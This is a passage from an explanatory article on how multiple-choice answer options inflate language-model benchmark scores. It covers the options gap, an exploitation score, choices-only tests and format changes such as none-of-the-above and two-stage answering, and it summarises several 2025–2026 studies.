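Another model might add the percentages together, conclude that the price fell by 5%, and get 72 / 0.95 = £75.79. None of the options is close to that, so the model may suspect a mistake and start again. Picking the nearest option would give the wrong answer, because £75.79 is closer to £72 than to £80. This check also depends on which distractors the question writer chose. If one of them had been £75.79, the model would probably have chosen it.

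These methods are legitimate, and good exam candidates use them too. Elimination and substitution require some understanding of percentages. But a model can't use any of these methods when someone types in a question without answer options.

### An experiment with 27 models

Raman and colleagues measured the effect by giving 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without the answer options. The models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small non-reasoning model, to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The other reasoning models came from the DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Qwen3 families.

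The researchers used five formats. Comparing two of them, reasoning with the options and reasoning without them, measures the options gap directly. The other formats showed the options only after the model had reasoned, left out the question, or replaced the right answer with "none of the above".

Some of the benchmarks, such as GSM8K, originally had no options, so the team generated them. Others were already multiple choice, and the team removed questions that depended on their options. For MMLU, a short program removed questions containing phrases such as "which of the following" or "which statement", along with questions that had two identical options. The team checked how many questions remained in each subject and found no sign that the filter had affected reasoning subjects more than factual ones.

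A program then graded the free-form answers. It looked for a final answer in a box or, failing that, after the word "answer", and compared it with the key.

In the July 2025 version of the paper, all models above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options than without them. The difference was even larger for reasoning models, nearly all of which got more than 90% right with the options. Without the options, o3 got 77.34% right.

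The general range of 30 to 40 points doesn't fit o3, which scores 77.34% without options and so can gain at most 22.66 points from them. The range probably describes the large open-weight models in the study.

Across all models, the largest had the largest gaps, but among reasoning models the team found no correlation between size and reliance on the options. By the team's ranking, the three reasoning models that relied most on the options had fewer than 14 billion parameters. Small reasoning models already scored close to 100% with the options, so larger ones improved mainly on free-form answers, which narrowed the gap.

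It is less clear why reasoning models should gain more from the options than ordinary models do. Reasoning models write more, which gives them more room to try each option. Their training may also contribute, if it included multiple-choice questions they could solve by using the options.

### How often models pick the nearest option

Raman's team tested one possible explanation, that models pick the option nearest to their free-form answer. Among the questions that a model got right with the options and wrong without them, this strategy would account for about 23% of the successes for reasoning models. For ordinary models, the figure ranged from 18% for Qwen2.5 14B to 86% for Gemma 3 12B.

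Reasoning models may choose this way even less than 23% of the time. If a wrong number is equally likely to be nearest to any of four options, it will be nearest to the right one 25% of the time by chance. The free-form answer also comes from a separate run, so the model may have reached a different number when it could see the options.

Most of the gap must therefore have other causes. Raman and colleagues suggest that models work backwards from the options, eliminate unlikely ones and pick up on patterns in them. The team confirmed that models can use these patterns without the question by showing that reasoning models beat chance when given only the options. The nearest-option test doesn't separate the remaining causes from each other or from grading errors.

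A revised version of the paper, with the same number of models and benchmarks, appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Its abstract, reprinted by the Canadian research institute Amii (2026), describes the gains from options as "large" and "misleading" but gives no figure. The abstract is also more cautious in its wording about letting models reason before they see the options, because most reasoning models reason again once the options appear.

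### The exploitation score

To separate blind guessing from other uses of the options, let A_FT be a model's free-form accuracy and A_MC its accuracy when it reasons over k options. If the options help only through blind guessing, the usual formula for guessing gives an expected multiple-choice accuracy of

A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k

Raman's team made this adjustment to free-form scores and found that nearly every model still did better with the options. The amount by which a model beats the adjusted score is its *exploitation score*, E:

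E = A_MC − A_FT − (1 − A_FT)/k

Collecting the terms in A_FT gives a form that is easier to calculate:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k

A model that gets 90% with four options and 60% without them has E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20. Guessing accounts for 10 points of the 30-point gap but doesn't explain the other 20.

E is smaller than the share of questions that the options helped the model solve, because the model would have guessed some of those correctly anyway. If that share is h, then E = h(k − 1)/k. Here h is 0.20 / 0.75, or about 27%.

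E also depends on the number of options, k. With ten options instead of four, the same two accuracies give an E of 26 points, because blind guessing would have added only 4 points. If a benchmark's questions have different numbers of options, an evaluator should calculate the gain from guessing using the average of 1/k over the questions the model got wrong in free-form answers.

Two models with the same options gap can have very different exploitation scores. The models in the table are invented, and every question has four options.

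| Percentage points | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with options | 95 | 90 | 60 |
| Free-form accuracy | 65 | 60 | 30 |
| Options gap | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Expected from blind guessing | 8.75 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Exploitation score, E | 21.25 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Largest possible E | 26.25 | 30 | 52.5 |

The last row is the ceiling on E, (1 − A_FT)(k − 1)/k, which a model would reach if it got everything right with the options. This ceiling can hide differences. On four-option questions, o3's free-form accuracy of 77.34% would limit its E to 17 points, however well it used the options. A low E for a strong model is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the options.

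Dividing E by its largest possible value corrects for this. The results for P, Q and R are 81%, 67% and 24%. Each percentage estimates how often seeing the options lets the model solve a question it couldn't answer without them. The estimate is unstable for very strong models because few such questions are left.

### When guessing isn't blind

E assumes that a model which can't produce the answer chooses at random, but partial knowledge often lets it do better than chance. If the model that scores 90% with the options and 60% without them could always rule out one of the four options, guessing would bring it to 73.3%, and E would fall from 20 points to 16.7. If it could rule out two, guessing would bring it to 80%, and E would be 10.

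Whether using partial knowledge to rule out answer options should count as exploiting them depends on what claim the score is used to support. A doctor who can rule out two of four diagnoses knows something useful, and a test of medical knowledge might reasonably give credit for it. But someone who asks the model for a diagnosis and gets the wrong one doesn't benefit from the model's partial knowledge.

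A model can also score below chance on the questions it gets wrong in free-form answers, because its wrong answer may be one of the options. For example, a model that tries to undo the 25% cut by adding 25% to £72 gets £90, sees it among the options and chooses it. Suppose this happens on half of those questions and the model guesses blindly on the other half. Its expected score with the options is then 60 + 20/4 = 65%, which leaves 25 points to explain, so E is too low.

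### Errors in grading

A strict grader can make the options gap look larger than it is, because it rejects some correct free-form answers but grades letter choices reliably. For example, the comparison code that Raman's team published rounds a numerical key to as many decimal places as the model's answer and requires an exact match. If the key is 75.8 and the model writes 75.79, the code marks the answer wrong, although it may be more precise than the key.

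When an answer isn't a plain number, the code parses the answer and the key as algebraic expressions and checks whether their difference simplifies to zero. This matches 1/2 with 0.5, but not "hypertension" with "high blood pressure".

An evaluator can calculate how inaccurate the grading would have to be to explain a result. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 15% of correct free-form answers and never accepts a wrong one. A measured free-form accuracy of 60% then corresponds to a true accuracy of 60 / 0.85 = 70.6%. If multiple-choice accuracy is 90%, the options gap shrinks from 30 points to 19.4, and E falls from 20 to about 12. For E to be zero, the grader would have to reject about 31% of correct answers, which seems unlikely for arithmetic but not for questions whose answers are phrases.

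Filtering can cause a similar error. A question such as "What is the best explanation for this result?" may have several good answers, but it contains none of the phrases that the MMLU filter searches for. If it stays in the test, the model will often lose the mark in the free-form version for giving a good answer that differs from the key.

### Large gaps with a more flexible grader

Language models can grade free-form answers by meaning, which removes much of the problem with synonyms. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to grade 14 models' free-form answers to medical questions. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the answer options to 50.9% without them, and the MedGemma models' accuracy dropped the most.

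The 31-point gap under a flexible grader is good evidence that strict grading isn't the only cause of large gaps. If all the questions had four options, the averages would give an E of about 19 points. The 82.3% may include PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions that the researchers left out of the free-form test. Leaving it out of both figures would change the gap by at most about 1.5 points, because the models' scores on it were close to the average.

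A more serious problem is that the researchers removed the options from all 2,576 questions in the other three benchmarks, whether or not the questions made sense without them. Many of these questions describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or a decision about treatment. Two doctors might reasonably order different tests first, and a candidate can see from the options which decision the examiners had in mind. The judge compared each free-form answer with a single key, so it could mark a sensible alternative wrong. Some of the gap therefore comes from ambiguous questions, and the study doesn't show how much.

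Gaps can be much smaller in other tests. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared the two formats on questions from one day, 6 April 2026. The gap was about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, 13% for Grok 4, 15% for GPT-5 and 22% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest and weakest of the four, gained most from the options, which is the opposite of the overall pattern in Raman's experiment.

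The paper's explanation is that a chatbot that finds the exact fact it needs doesn't have to rely on the options, while one that finds only part of the information can use them to eliminate wrong answers. This is plausible, but one day's questions are too few to say much about differences of two or three points. The models ranked in the same order in both formats, so a buyer who only wanted to know which chatbot was best could have used either.

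The size of the gap depends on the subject, the models and the grading, so an evaluator can't subtract the gap measured on one benchmark from a score on another.

### When options make a model worse

Options can also lower a model's accuracy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on HiToM, a benchmark of stories about what characters believe, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. The correct answers appear word for word in the stories, so models' responses are easy to grade without options. Removing the options substantially raised the accuracy of reasoning models and of hybrid models with thinking on, but the accuracy of Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%.

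In the failures the researchers examined, reasoning models given answer options often stopped following the story step by step. They looked for reasons to support each option and settled on one that only superficially matched the text. Without the options, they reasoned through the events in order.

Gains and losses can cancel out within a benchmark, so a small options gap doesn't prove that the options had little effect. Comparing the two formats question by question shows the gains and losses separately. The table gives invented results for 1,000 four-option questions.

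| | Right without options | Wrong without options |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with options** | 570 | 330 |
| **Wrong with options** | 30 | 70 |

Out of 1,000 questions, the model got 900 right with the options and 600 without them, a gap of 30 percentage points. It got 330 questions right only with the options and 30 right only without them. If both counts had been 180, the gap would have been zero even though more than a third of the results had changed.

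Some results would change even if the options had no effect, because a model may give different answers when it tries the same question twice. Running the free-form version a second time shows how many changes to expect from this alone.

The evaluator can then read a sample of the chains of thought from the 330 questions that the model got right only with options, and label how it used them. Four labels would cover the coat problem: elimination, substitution, picking the nearest option, and starting again after finding no match. Blind guessing should account for about 100 correct answers among the 400 questions that the model got wrong without options, so some of the chains may contain no useful strategy. This is harder with commercial models that hide their reasoning, and even a visible chain may omit some of what influenced the choice.

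### What a wrong option reveals about the mistake

Question writers often base distractors on common mistakes, so that a wrong answer suggests which mistake led to it. In the coat problem, choosing £96 suggests that the model undid the cut but not the rise. A developer might count such choices to decide which skill needs more training.

The 2026 version of Raman's paper tested this practice. According to the abstract on Amii's page, the researchers chose benchmarks whose solutions can be written as computer programs and had the models write them. They ran each program on a range of inputs and compared the results. The programs revealed kinds of failure that the models' choices among the options had obscured. Raman and colleagues conclude that the wrong option a model picks often misrepresents its actual mistake.

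The coat problem shows why varying the inputs helps. A model that chooses £72 may have assumed that the rise and the cut cancel out, or it may have tried to reverse them by adding 25% to the final price and then taking off 20%. Both mistakes give £72 here, but they give different results when the percentages change.

| Method, with a final price of £72 | 20% rise, 25% cut | 50% rise, 20% cut |
|---|---|---|
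| Correct | £80 | £60 |
| Assumes that the changes cancel out | £72 | £72 |
| Adds the cut back, then takes off the rise | £72 | £43.20 |

The model that got £75.79 by mistakenly adding the percentages might also choose £72, because no option matches its answer and £72 is the nearest.

Testing the programs a model writes is also an imperfect way to find its mistakes, because writing a general program is a different task from solving one problem in words, and the model may use a different method for each. The computer also does the arithmetic, so a model that often multiplies wrongly might still write a perfect program. This change of task could explain some of the mismatch between options and programs.

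Educational researchers found a similar problem in children in the 1980s. In *Open-Ended Versus Multiple-Choice Response Formats*, Birenbaum and Tatsuoka gave 285 American eighth-graders a 38-question test on adding fractions. Of these students, 148 wrote their own answers and 137 chose from options. Each multiple-choice question had five wrong options, based on the most frequent errors in an earlier open-ended test.

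Average scores in the two groups did not differ significantly, but the wrong answers did. The researchers compared each pupil's pattern of answers with the patterns that particular misunderstandings would produce. For 84.5% of the pupils who wrote their own answers, the closest match was a misunderstanding that made sense, compared with 63.5% of those who chose from options. The multiple-choice group also made more types of error per pupil, even though their distractors covered only 20 types and the open answers contained 69.

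Birenbaum and Tatsuoka suggest that pupils with options took cues from the distractors and judged whether an answer looked right instead of doing the whole calculation. Pupils who hadn't mastered fractions then applied their mistaken rules less consistently. The two groups took the test in different years, so differences between the classes may partly explain the result, but the similar average scores make a large difference in ability unlikely.

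The free-form run used to measure the options gap also records the model's own wrong answers, which are better for diagnosing its mistakes. An evaluator could then change the numbers in the questions it got wrong and run them again to see whether the model makes the same mistake each time.

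## Testing a model with the options alone

Some multiple-choice questions give away the answer in their options. Chandak and colleagues found one in MMLU-Pro about the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas expands reversibly at a constant temperature. Nine of its ten options are numbers followed by J/K, the unit of entropy, and the tenth is just "0". That answer is correct because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains, but someone who knew no physics could pick it as the only option without a unit.

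A *choices-only test* measures how much information of this kind a model can find in a benchmark's options. The model has to choose an option without seeing the question. Accuracy above chance means that something about the options points to the key, but the model may not rely on that information when it can also see the question. For example, Gemma 3 27B saw the entropy question in full, calculated the change for the gas alone as 2.88 J/K, and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K. It didn't use the missing unit, which would have led it to the right answer.

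### Running the test

An evaluator can run the test on any benchmark as follows:

1. Delete the stem of each question and keep the options. Tell the model that the question is missing and that it must still choose a letter.
2. Use the same reasoning settings as in the ordinary run.
3. Ask about each set of options several times, with the key in a different position each time.
4. Count refusals and unreadable replies separately from wrong answers.
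5. Compare the accuracy with chance, using the average of 1/k if the number of options varies.

The wording of the prompt affects accuracy because some models decline to answer a question they can't see. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2026) told models to use "any strategy necessary". When they switched to a standard evaluation prompt, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning fell from 48.4% to 41.3% on ARC's school science questions. They attributed such drops mainly to refusals.

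The third step prevents a habit from passing for insight. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested models on the options of 8,128 questions from a Ukrainian exam for appeal-court judges. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, apparently better than the 25% expected by chance. But it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct more often than any other letter. To find what a habit earns on its own, let q be the share of times the model picks each position and g the share of keys in that position. The expected accuracy is

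q_A g_A + q_B g_B + q_C g_C + q_D g_D

which for Llama comes to 28.7%, almost its whole score.

Moving the correct answer to each position in turn removes the need for this correction. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the correct answer at a given position equals how often it picks that position. The four accuracies must then add up to 100%, with an average of 25%. On a sample of 400 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% with the correct answer at A and 65.0% with it at D, so it had a strong bias toward the last position. But its four accuracies added up to 142.7%, so the content of the options also helped it pick the correct answer.

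### Training a classifier on the options

Prompting shows what a model can already do with the options alone. A researcher can also train a model as a classifier on many sets of options with the correct one marked, then test it on new sets. Chandak and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained it on a benchmark's training questions if there were any. Otherwise, they trained it on half of the test questions and tested it on the other half.

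To compare benchmarks with different numbers of options, the table converts each accuracy A to a normalised score, (kA − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options. This is a form of the usual correction for guessing. A score of 0 means chance accuracy and 1 means perfect accuracy.

| Benchmark | Chance | Classifier's accuracy | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
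| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |

Experts wrote SuperGPQA, a larger successor to GPQA, with the help of language models. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. Its makers released a second version, with one right and one wrong option per question, after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out scored well on the first version.

These results show that the options contain a signal, but not that any model under evaluation uses it. The same Qwen3-4B scored 23%, or 0.14 on the normalised scale, when it was only prompted with MMLU-Pro's options, without training. The classifier did much better because it had learned from labelled examples what this benchmark's correct options look like. A model under evaluation normally hasn't had that training, though it may have had something similar if its developer trained it on multiple-choice questions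 from the same source.

A weak classifier's failure to find the right answers from the options alone is poor evidence that the options contain no clues. DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, did about as well as Qwen3-4B on MMLU and TruthfulQA v2 but learned nothing from the benchmarks with ten options.

### Why two studies disagree about MMLU-Pro

By the classifier's results, MMLU-Pro leaks nearly twice as much as MMLU. Raman and colleagues found the opposite for most of the 27 models they prompted to reason over the options alone, using the same normalised score. All but two of the ordinary models, both from Mistral, scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Reasoning models often did too, although they scored higher on MMLU-Pro than ordinary models did on MMLU.

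The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different signals. A prompted model has to use what it already knows to judge which option looks right, and nine distractors give it more plausible wrong answers than three do. MMLU-Pro also excludes questions that most models answered correctly, probably including many whose options gave the answer away.

A trained classifier can also learn who wrote each option. In MMLU-Pro, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra distractors, but people wrote the correct answers to the questions taken from MMLU. According to *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026), distractors written by different language models resemble one another but are generally unlike those people write.

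A classifier that could spot all six machine-written distractors in a question taken from MMLU would be left with the key and the three original distractors. It would score 25% by guessing at random among these four, or 39% if it chose among them as accurately as the actual classifier did on MMLU itself. The second figure is close to the 41% that Chandak's team observed. Neither team tested whether spotting machine-written distractors explains the result.

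The pattern is similar on HellaSwag, where models choose the most sensible continuation of a short text. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that researchers selected partly to reduce leakage to prompted models, but Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. Reducing leakage to prompted models can evidently still leave many cues that a trained classifier can use.

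The classifier also scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model had written everything, including the right answers, so authorship can't be the only signal. That model must have written right answers differently from wrong ones. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) describes one such difference in some machine-written questions, where every wrong answer contained a negation and the right answer didn't.

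Machine-written distractors can have other faults. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used language models to check benchmarks against rules that educators follow when writing questions. They found implausible distractors in 7% of MMLU questions and 17% of MMLU-Pro questions, and more than one right answer in 10% of MMLU questions and 22% of MMLU-Pro questions. In one MMLU-Pro question about the change in an element's atomic number, the key is "zero" and a distractor is "does not change". A duplicate like this lowers scores only because models must choose between two right answers.

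### Does reasoning help when the question is missing?

In the experiment by Raman and colleagues, even the weakest reasoning model outscored the best ordinary model when both were given only the options. The highest score, from Qwen3 32B, was 13 points above chance. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80%. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

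Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Every model answered with and without the question, and with and without reasoning. For models with a reasoning setting, they used "none" and "medium". For the others, they either asked for a chain of thought or left it out.

Reasoning raised accuracy significantly in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the full question, but in only 15 when they saw the options alone. All models scored well above chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, or about 0.41 on the normalised scale.

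The measured gains may be too small because evaluators can't turn off Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking. The researchers left DeepSeek-R1 and a thinking version of Qwen3 out of their main results because they couldn't stop either model from reasoning.

Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high made it write much more but improved its accuracy with the options alone only slightly. Longer reasoning didn't significantly improve its accuracy on full questions either, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of removing the question.

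They also trained two copies of a small Qwen model, one to answer directly and the other, by reinforcement learning, to reason first. The reasoning copy was not much better with the options alone but gained more on full questions. At this scale, reasoning training mainly helped the model use the question. Ovcharov likewise concluded that reasoning doesn't explain why some models do so well without the question, although Gemini 3.1 Pro scored six points higher at its default thinking level than at LOW.

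On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answering without reasoning did almost as well with the options alone as with the full question. Their direct scores are therefore weak evidence that they understood the questions. Reasoning clearly widened the gap between full-question and options-only scores, so an evaluator who plans to publish both direct and reasoning scores should run the options-only test in both modes.

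### How models choose without a question

To find out how models succeed, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read 180 chains of thought that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 had written about ARC options. One author sorted the strategies into types, and another independently labelled 20 of the chains and agreed with the first 93% of the time.

The models recalled facts about the options, eliminated statements that were false in any context, looked for patterns, and tried to guess the missing question. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, one model reasoned that the question probably asked for a renewable resource and chose trees. Some reasoning chains relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. These cues were more common in failures than in successes.

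When a model guessed the question and chose the right option, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

This contrast is less informative than it looks, because a model that chooses the wrong option will almost always guess the wrong question. The guessed question has to fit the chosen option, so a model that chose aluminium would be unlikely to guess a question about renewable resources. The 83% also doesn't show whether the model guessed the question before it chose the option. A model could pick trees as the odd one out and then think of a question to which trees would be the answer.

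That alternative is hard to rule out because a chain of thought may not reveal what led to the choice. The researchers made three checks:

- Models usually gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so writing the chain hadn't greatly changed their choices.
- GPT-5 could tell from a chain which option the model had chosen more than 90% of the time.
- When the researchers tampered with the options of 42 questions, for example by duplicating the key or replacing an option with "banana", the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer.

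The chains passed all three tests, but a made-up justification could pass the first two just as easily. The tampering test is stronger, though a chain that points out a banana among scientific aims might still omit the model's tendency to pick long options. The researchers call the chains "soft evidence". The chains help identify possible strategies, but they are weak evidence of how often a model's choice depended on each one.

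Memory is another possible explanation, since ARC and MMLU have been public for years. Ovcharov tested for it by hiding one distractor and asking the model to reproduce it. A model can't work out an examiner's wrong answer from the law, so an exact reproduction suggests the model has seen the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 8.6% of the hidden distractors almost word for word, and GPT-5.4 reproduced 6.4%. Given only the options, neither model did better on those questions than on the others, so memory probably doesn't explain their success on this exam.

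### Is it a flaw in the test?

Researchers have often treated a high choices-only score as proof that a benchmark is bad. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger object that inferring the question from the options and then answering it requires the kind of knowledge the test is meant to measure.

*BenchMarker* accounts for this objection. It counts a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer from those options doesn't match the original. On TruthfulQA, the second condition reduced the share of questions with apparent shortcuts from 83% to 6%. The 6% is probably too low, because a model that picks the correct answer for a bad reason can still come up with a matching question afterwards. The share was 12% for both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, but those figures aren't corrected for guessing, which succeeds more often with MMLU's four options than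 with MMLU-Pro's ten.

The Ukrainian exam provides better evidence that models use knowledge to answer from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option would score only 27.8%, and searching Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option would score 12.8%. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions", a phrase from the Civil Code, and one wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". A model that has learned the Civil Code's wording can recognise the real phrase without seeing the question.

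Models that rely mainly on such cues should do badly when the same options come with a different question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share two options but have different answers. In one pair, "the sun" is right for one question and "the rain" for the other, so a model that ignores the question can't score above 50% over the pair. They assembled 820 such questions from six commonsense benchmarks and tested 12 models.

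The models ranked in almost the same order as on the original benchmarks. The reported correlations imply that only three or four of the 66 pairs of models swapped order. So no model owed its rank mainly to shortcuts, but shortcuts could have raised every model's score by a similar amount without changing the ranking. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model.

Both sides of the dispute are partly right, and which matters more depends on what the score is used to claim. A high score on the Ukrainian exam supports the claim that a model recognises correct statements of Ukrainian law. If the model can earn many of the marks without reading the question, the score is weaker evidence that it can tell which rule a question calls for. The dispute matters less for claims about how well a model answers people who supply no options, because the options gap measures the error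 directly.

An evaluator can't measure a model's real ability by subtracting its choices-only score from its ordinary score. If a model scores 90% with the question and 50% without it, its real ability isn't necessarily 40%, because it might have answered many of the questions it got right from the options alone without their help.

### Removing the questions that leak

A developer could delete every question that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov tried this on the full bank of 11,990 exam questions, giving Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of options eight times in random orders and rejecting any question it answered correctly at least five times. The model answered 1,419 questions correctly all eight times, where chance would predict fewer than one.

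The 8,128 questions that remained looked clean to Haiku and to most weaker models, but not to the strongest ones.

| Model | Accuracy with the options alone, after filtering |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used for the filter) | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% |

Haiku fell below chance because the filter kept the questions on which Haiku tended to choose a distractor. The lesson is to test with the strongest model available and to repeat the test when a stronger one appears.

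Changing the distractors isn't a reliable remedy either. When Ovcharov had them rewritten, accuracy without the question fell to 16.8%, but the options still gave information about the answer, because a test-taker could learn to avoid the one that looks best. Raman and colleagues also concluded that harder distractors aren't a reliable solution. Repairing individual questions can work. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose a car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model chose the bottle.

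Some options can't leak the answer in this way. In LEXam, a benchmark made from law exams, the four-option questions have options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the stem. Models scored at chance when they saw only the options. Even when a model scores at chance on the options alone, they can still help it once it sees the question. This is true of the four prices in the coat problem, which reveal almost nothing on their own.

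## Keeping the options but changing the format

Several format changes are meant to limit how much the options help a model that also sees the question. They change when the model sees the options, what the options are, or what the model has to do with them. All of them keep a fixed answer key, so a program can still do most of the grading.

### Reasoning first and choosing afterwards

In a *two-stage format*, the model first gets the stem alone and reasons to an answer. The evaluator then shows it the options and asks for a letter. Raman and colleagues didn't repeat the stem in the second message because it was already in the conversation.

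The format works best when the model's second reply is limited to one token. In the coat problem, a model that has already worked out £80 only has to find that price in the list. One token leaves no room for substitution, which would mean raising and cutting each of the four prices in turn, or for a second attempt at the problem. The model can still guess blindly or choose the nearest option. If it arrived at £79.20, it may well pick £80, since that takes no further working.

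Raman's team used the format to estimate how much models gain from reasoning over the question and the options together. Let A_MC be ordinary multiple-choice accuracy with reasoning, A_O accuracy in a choices-only test and A_2 accuracy in the two-stage format. Their measure is

(A_MC − A_O) − (A_2 − 1/k)

With four options and accuracies of 90%, 35% and 70%, this comes to 55 − 45 = 10 points. The estimate is cautious in two ways. It subtracts all the accuracy a model can achieve from the options alone, although the model might have answered some of those questions properly once it could read them. The team also counted a two-stage answer as right if either the free-form answer or the letter was right, which raises A_2 and so lowers the estimate. For all but one of the models they tested this way, the estimate was still positive.

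Raman and colleagues counted either answer because models sometimes gave the right free-form answer and then the wrong letter. The reported rate of such reversals ranges from 0.78% for Llama 3 8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. A model as capable as Qwen2.5 32B is unlikely to contradict its own answers so often, so the fault probably lies in how the program read the letter. They recommend reporting the reasoning and the selection separately, which would expose a problem like this.

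A reasoning model can defeat this format by reasoning again when the options appear. It is then taking a test close to the ordinary one, except that it already has a draft answer. The reasoning models Raman tested scored higher in this version than on ordinary multiple choice, though part of the gain came from giving credit if either the draft or the final answer was correct.

With some open-weight models, an evaluator can prevent the second round of reasoning. Raman's team switched off thinking in the Qwen3 models before asking for the letter, and these models gained more from reasoning over the options than any ordinary model did. An evaluator could also adapt the method of *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* by feeding back a chain of thought that the model wrote before seeing the options and reading the probability of each letter as the next token.

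Neither method works on commercial models that always reason and don't let the evaluator begin the reply. For these, a different model can match the answer to an option. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B match free-form medical answers to one of four options, or to "no clear match". It agreed with human annotators on 95.5% of 300 sampled answers, and at most 10% of the answers in any dataset had no clear match. The tested model isn't shown the options, so it can't use them. The evaluator needs to tell the matching model not to round, or it will match £79.20 to £80.

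### Adding "none of the above"

A model can recognise the key or work backwards from it only if the key is in the list. Raman's team therefore put "none of the above" (NOTA) in place of the key in 1/k of the questions, and in place of a random distractor in the rest. They worded it "No other option is correct" because they also shuffled the options, so NOTA might not come last.

With four options, NOTA is right a quarter of the time, so a model that always picks it scores no better than one that guesses at random. A model could safely ignore NOTA if it were never right, and could get full marks without reading the questions if it were always right.

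When Raman's models saw only the options, the reasoning models beat the ordinary ones by 12.63 points. Their lead shrank to 5.29 points when the options included "none of the above" (NOTA). Part of this drop came from the reasoning models' habit of choosing NOTA, so it is weaker evidence that NOTA removes clues than it appears. They picked NOTA 55.82% of the time, compared with 30.05% for ordinary models, although it was correct only 25% of the time. Their chains of thought suggest that they often took the missing question for a trick and NOTA for the usual answer to tricks. Choosing NOTA this often would have reduced their lead even if the other options contained as many clues as before.

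The team also tried NOTA with the full question. Most reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower than on ordinary multiple choice, and the smaller ones lost more. But this test also used the two-stage format, with reasoning in both stages, so NOTA may account for only part of the drop.

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) changes only the answer options. It replaces one randomly chosen option in each suitable question with "none of the above" (NOTA), so NOTA is correct with probability 1/k, where k is the number of options. Across 18 open-weight models answering directly, average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 58.5%. The models' ranking also changed, and Qwen2.5-7B went from about two points behind the much larger Llama-3.1-70B to 12 behind.

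With a chain of thought, two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost only 2.0 and 2.5 points on average across three versions of MMLU. These averages understate the effect of removing the correct option, because most questions kept theirs. Elhady's team left about 20% of the questions unchanged. If the rest all had four options, "none of the above" would be the right answer to about one question in five. If the whole loss came from those questions, accuracy on them fell by 10 points or more.

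The unchanged questions ask for the best answer rather than the only correct one. If the evaluator removes the best treatment from a list, the second-best treatment becomes the best one available and NOTA is wrong. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find such questions, and it caught nearly 99% of them. An evaluator working in another subject would have to check that the classifier works there.

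### Does a drop show weak reasoning?

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. A clinician confirmed that the replacement was correct in 68 of them. They prompted six models to reason step by step through both versions of those 68 questions, and all six did worse on the altered version.

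| Model | Original questions | Key replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

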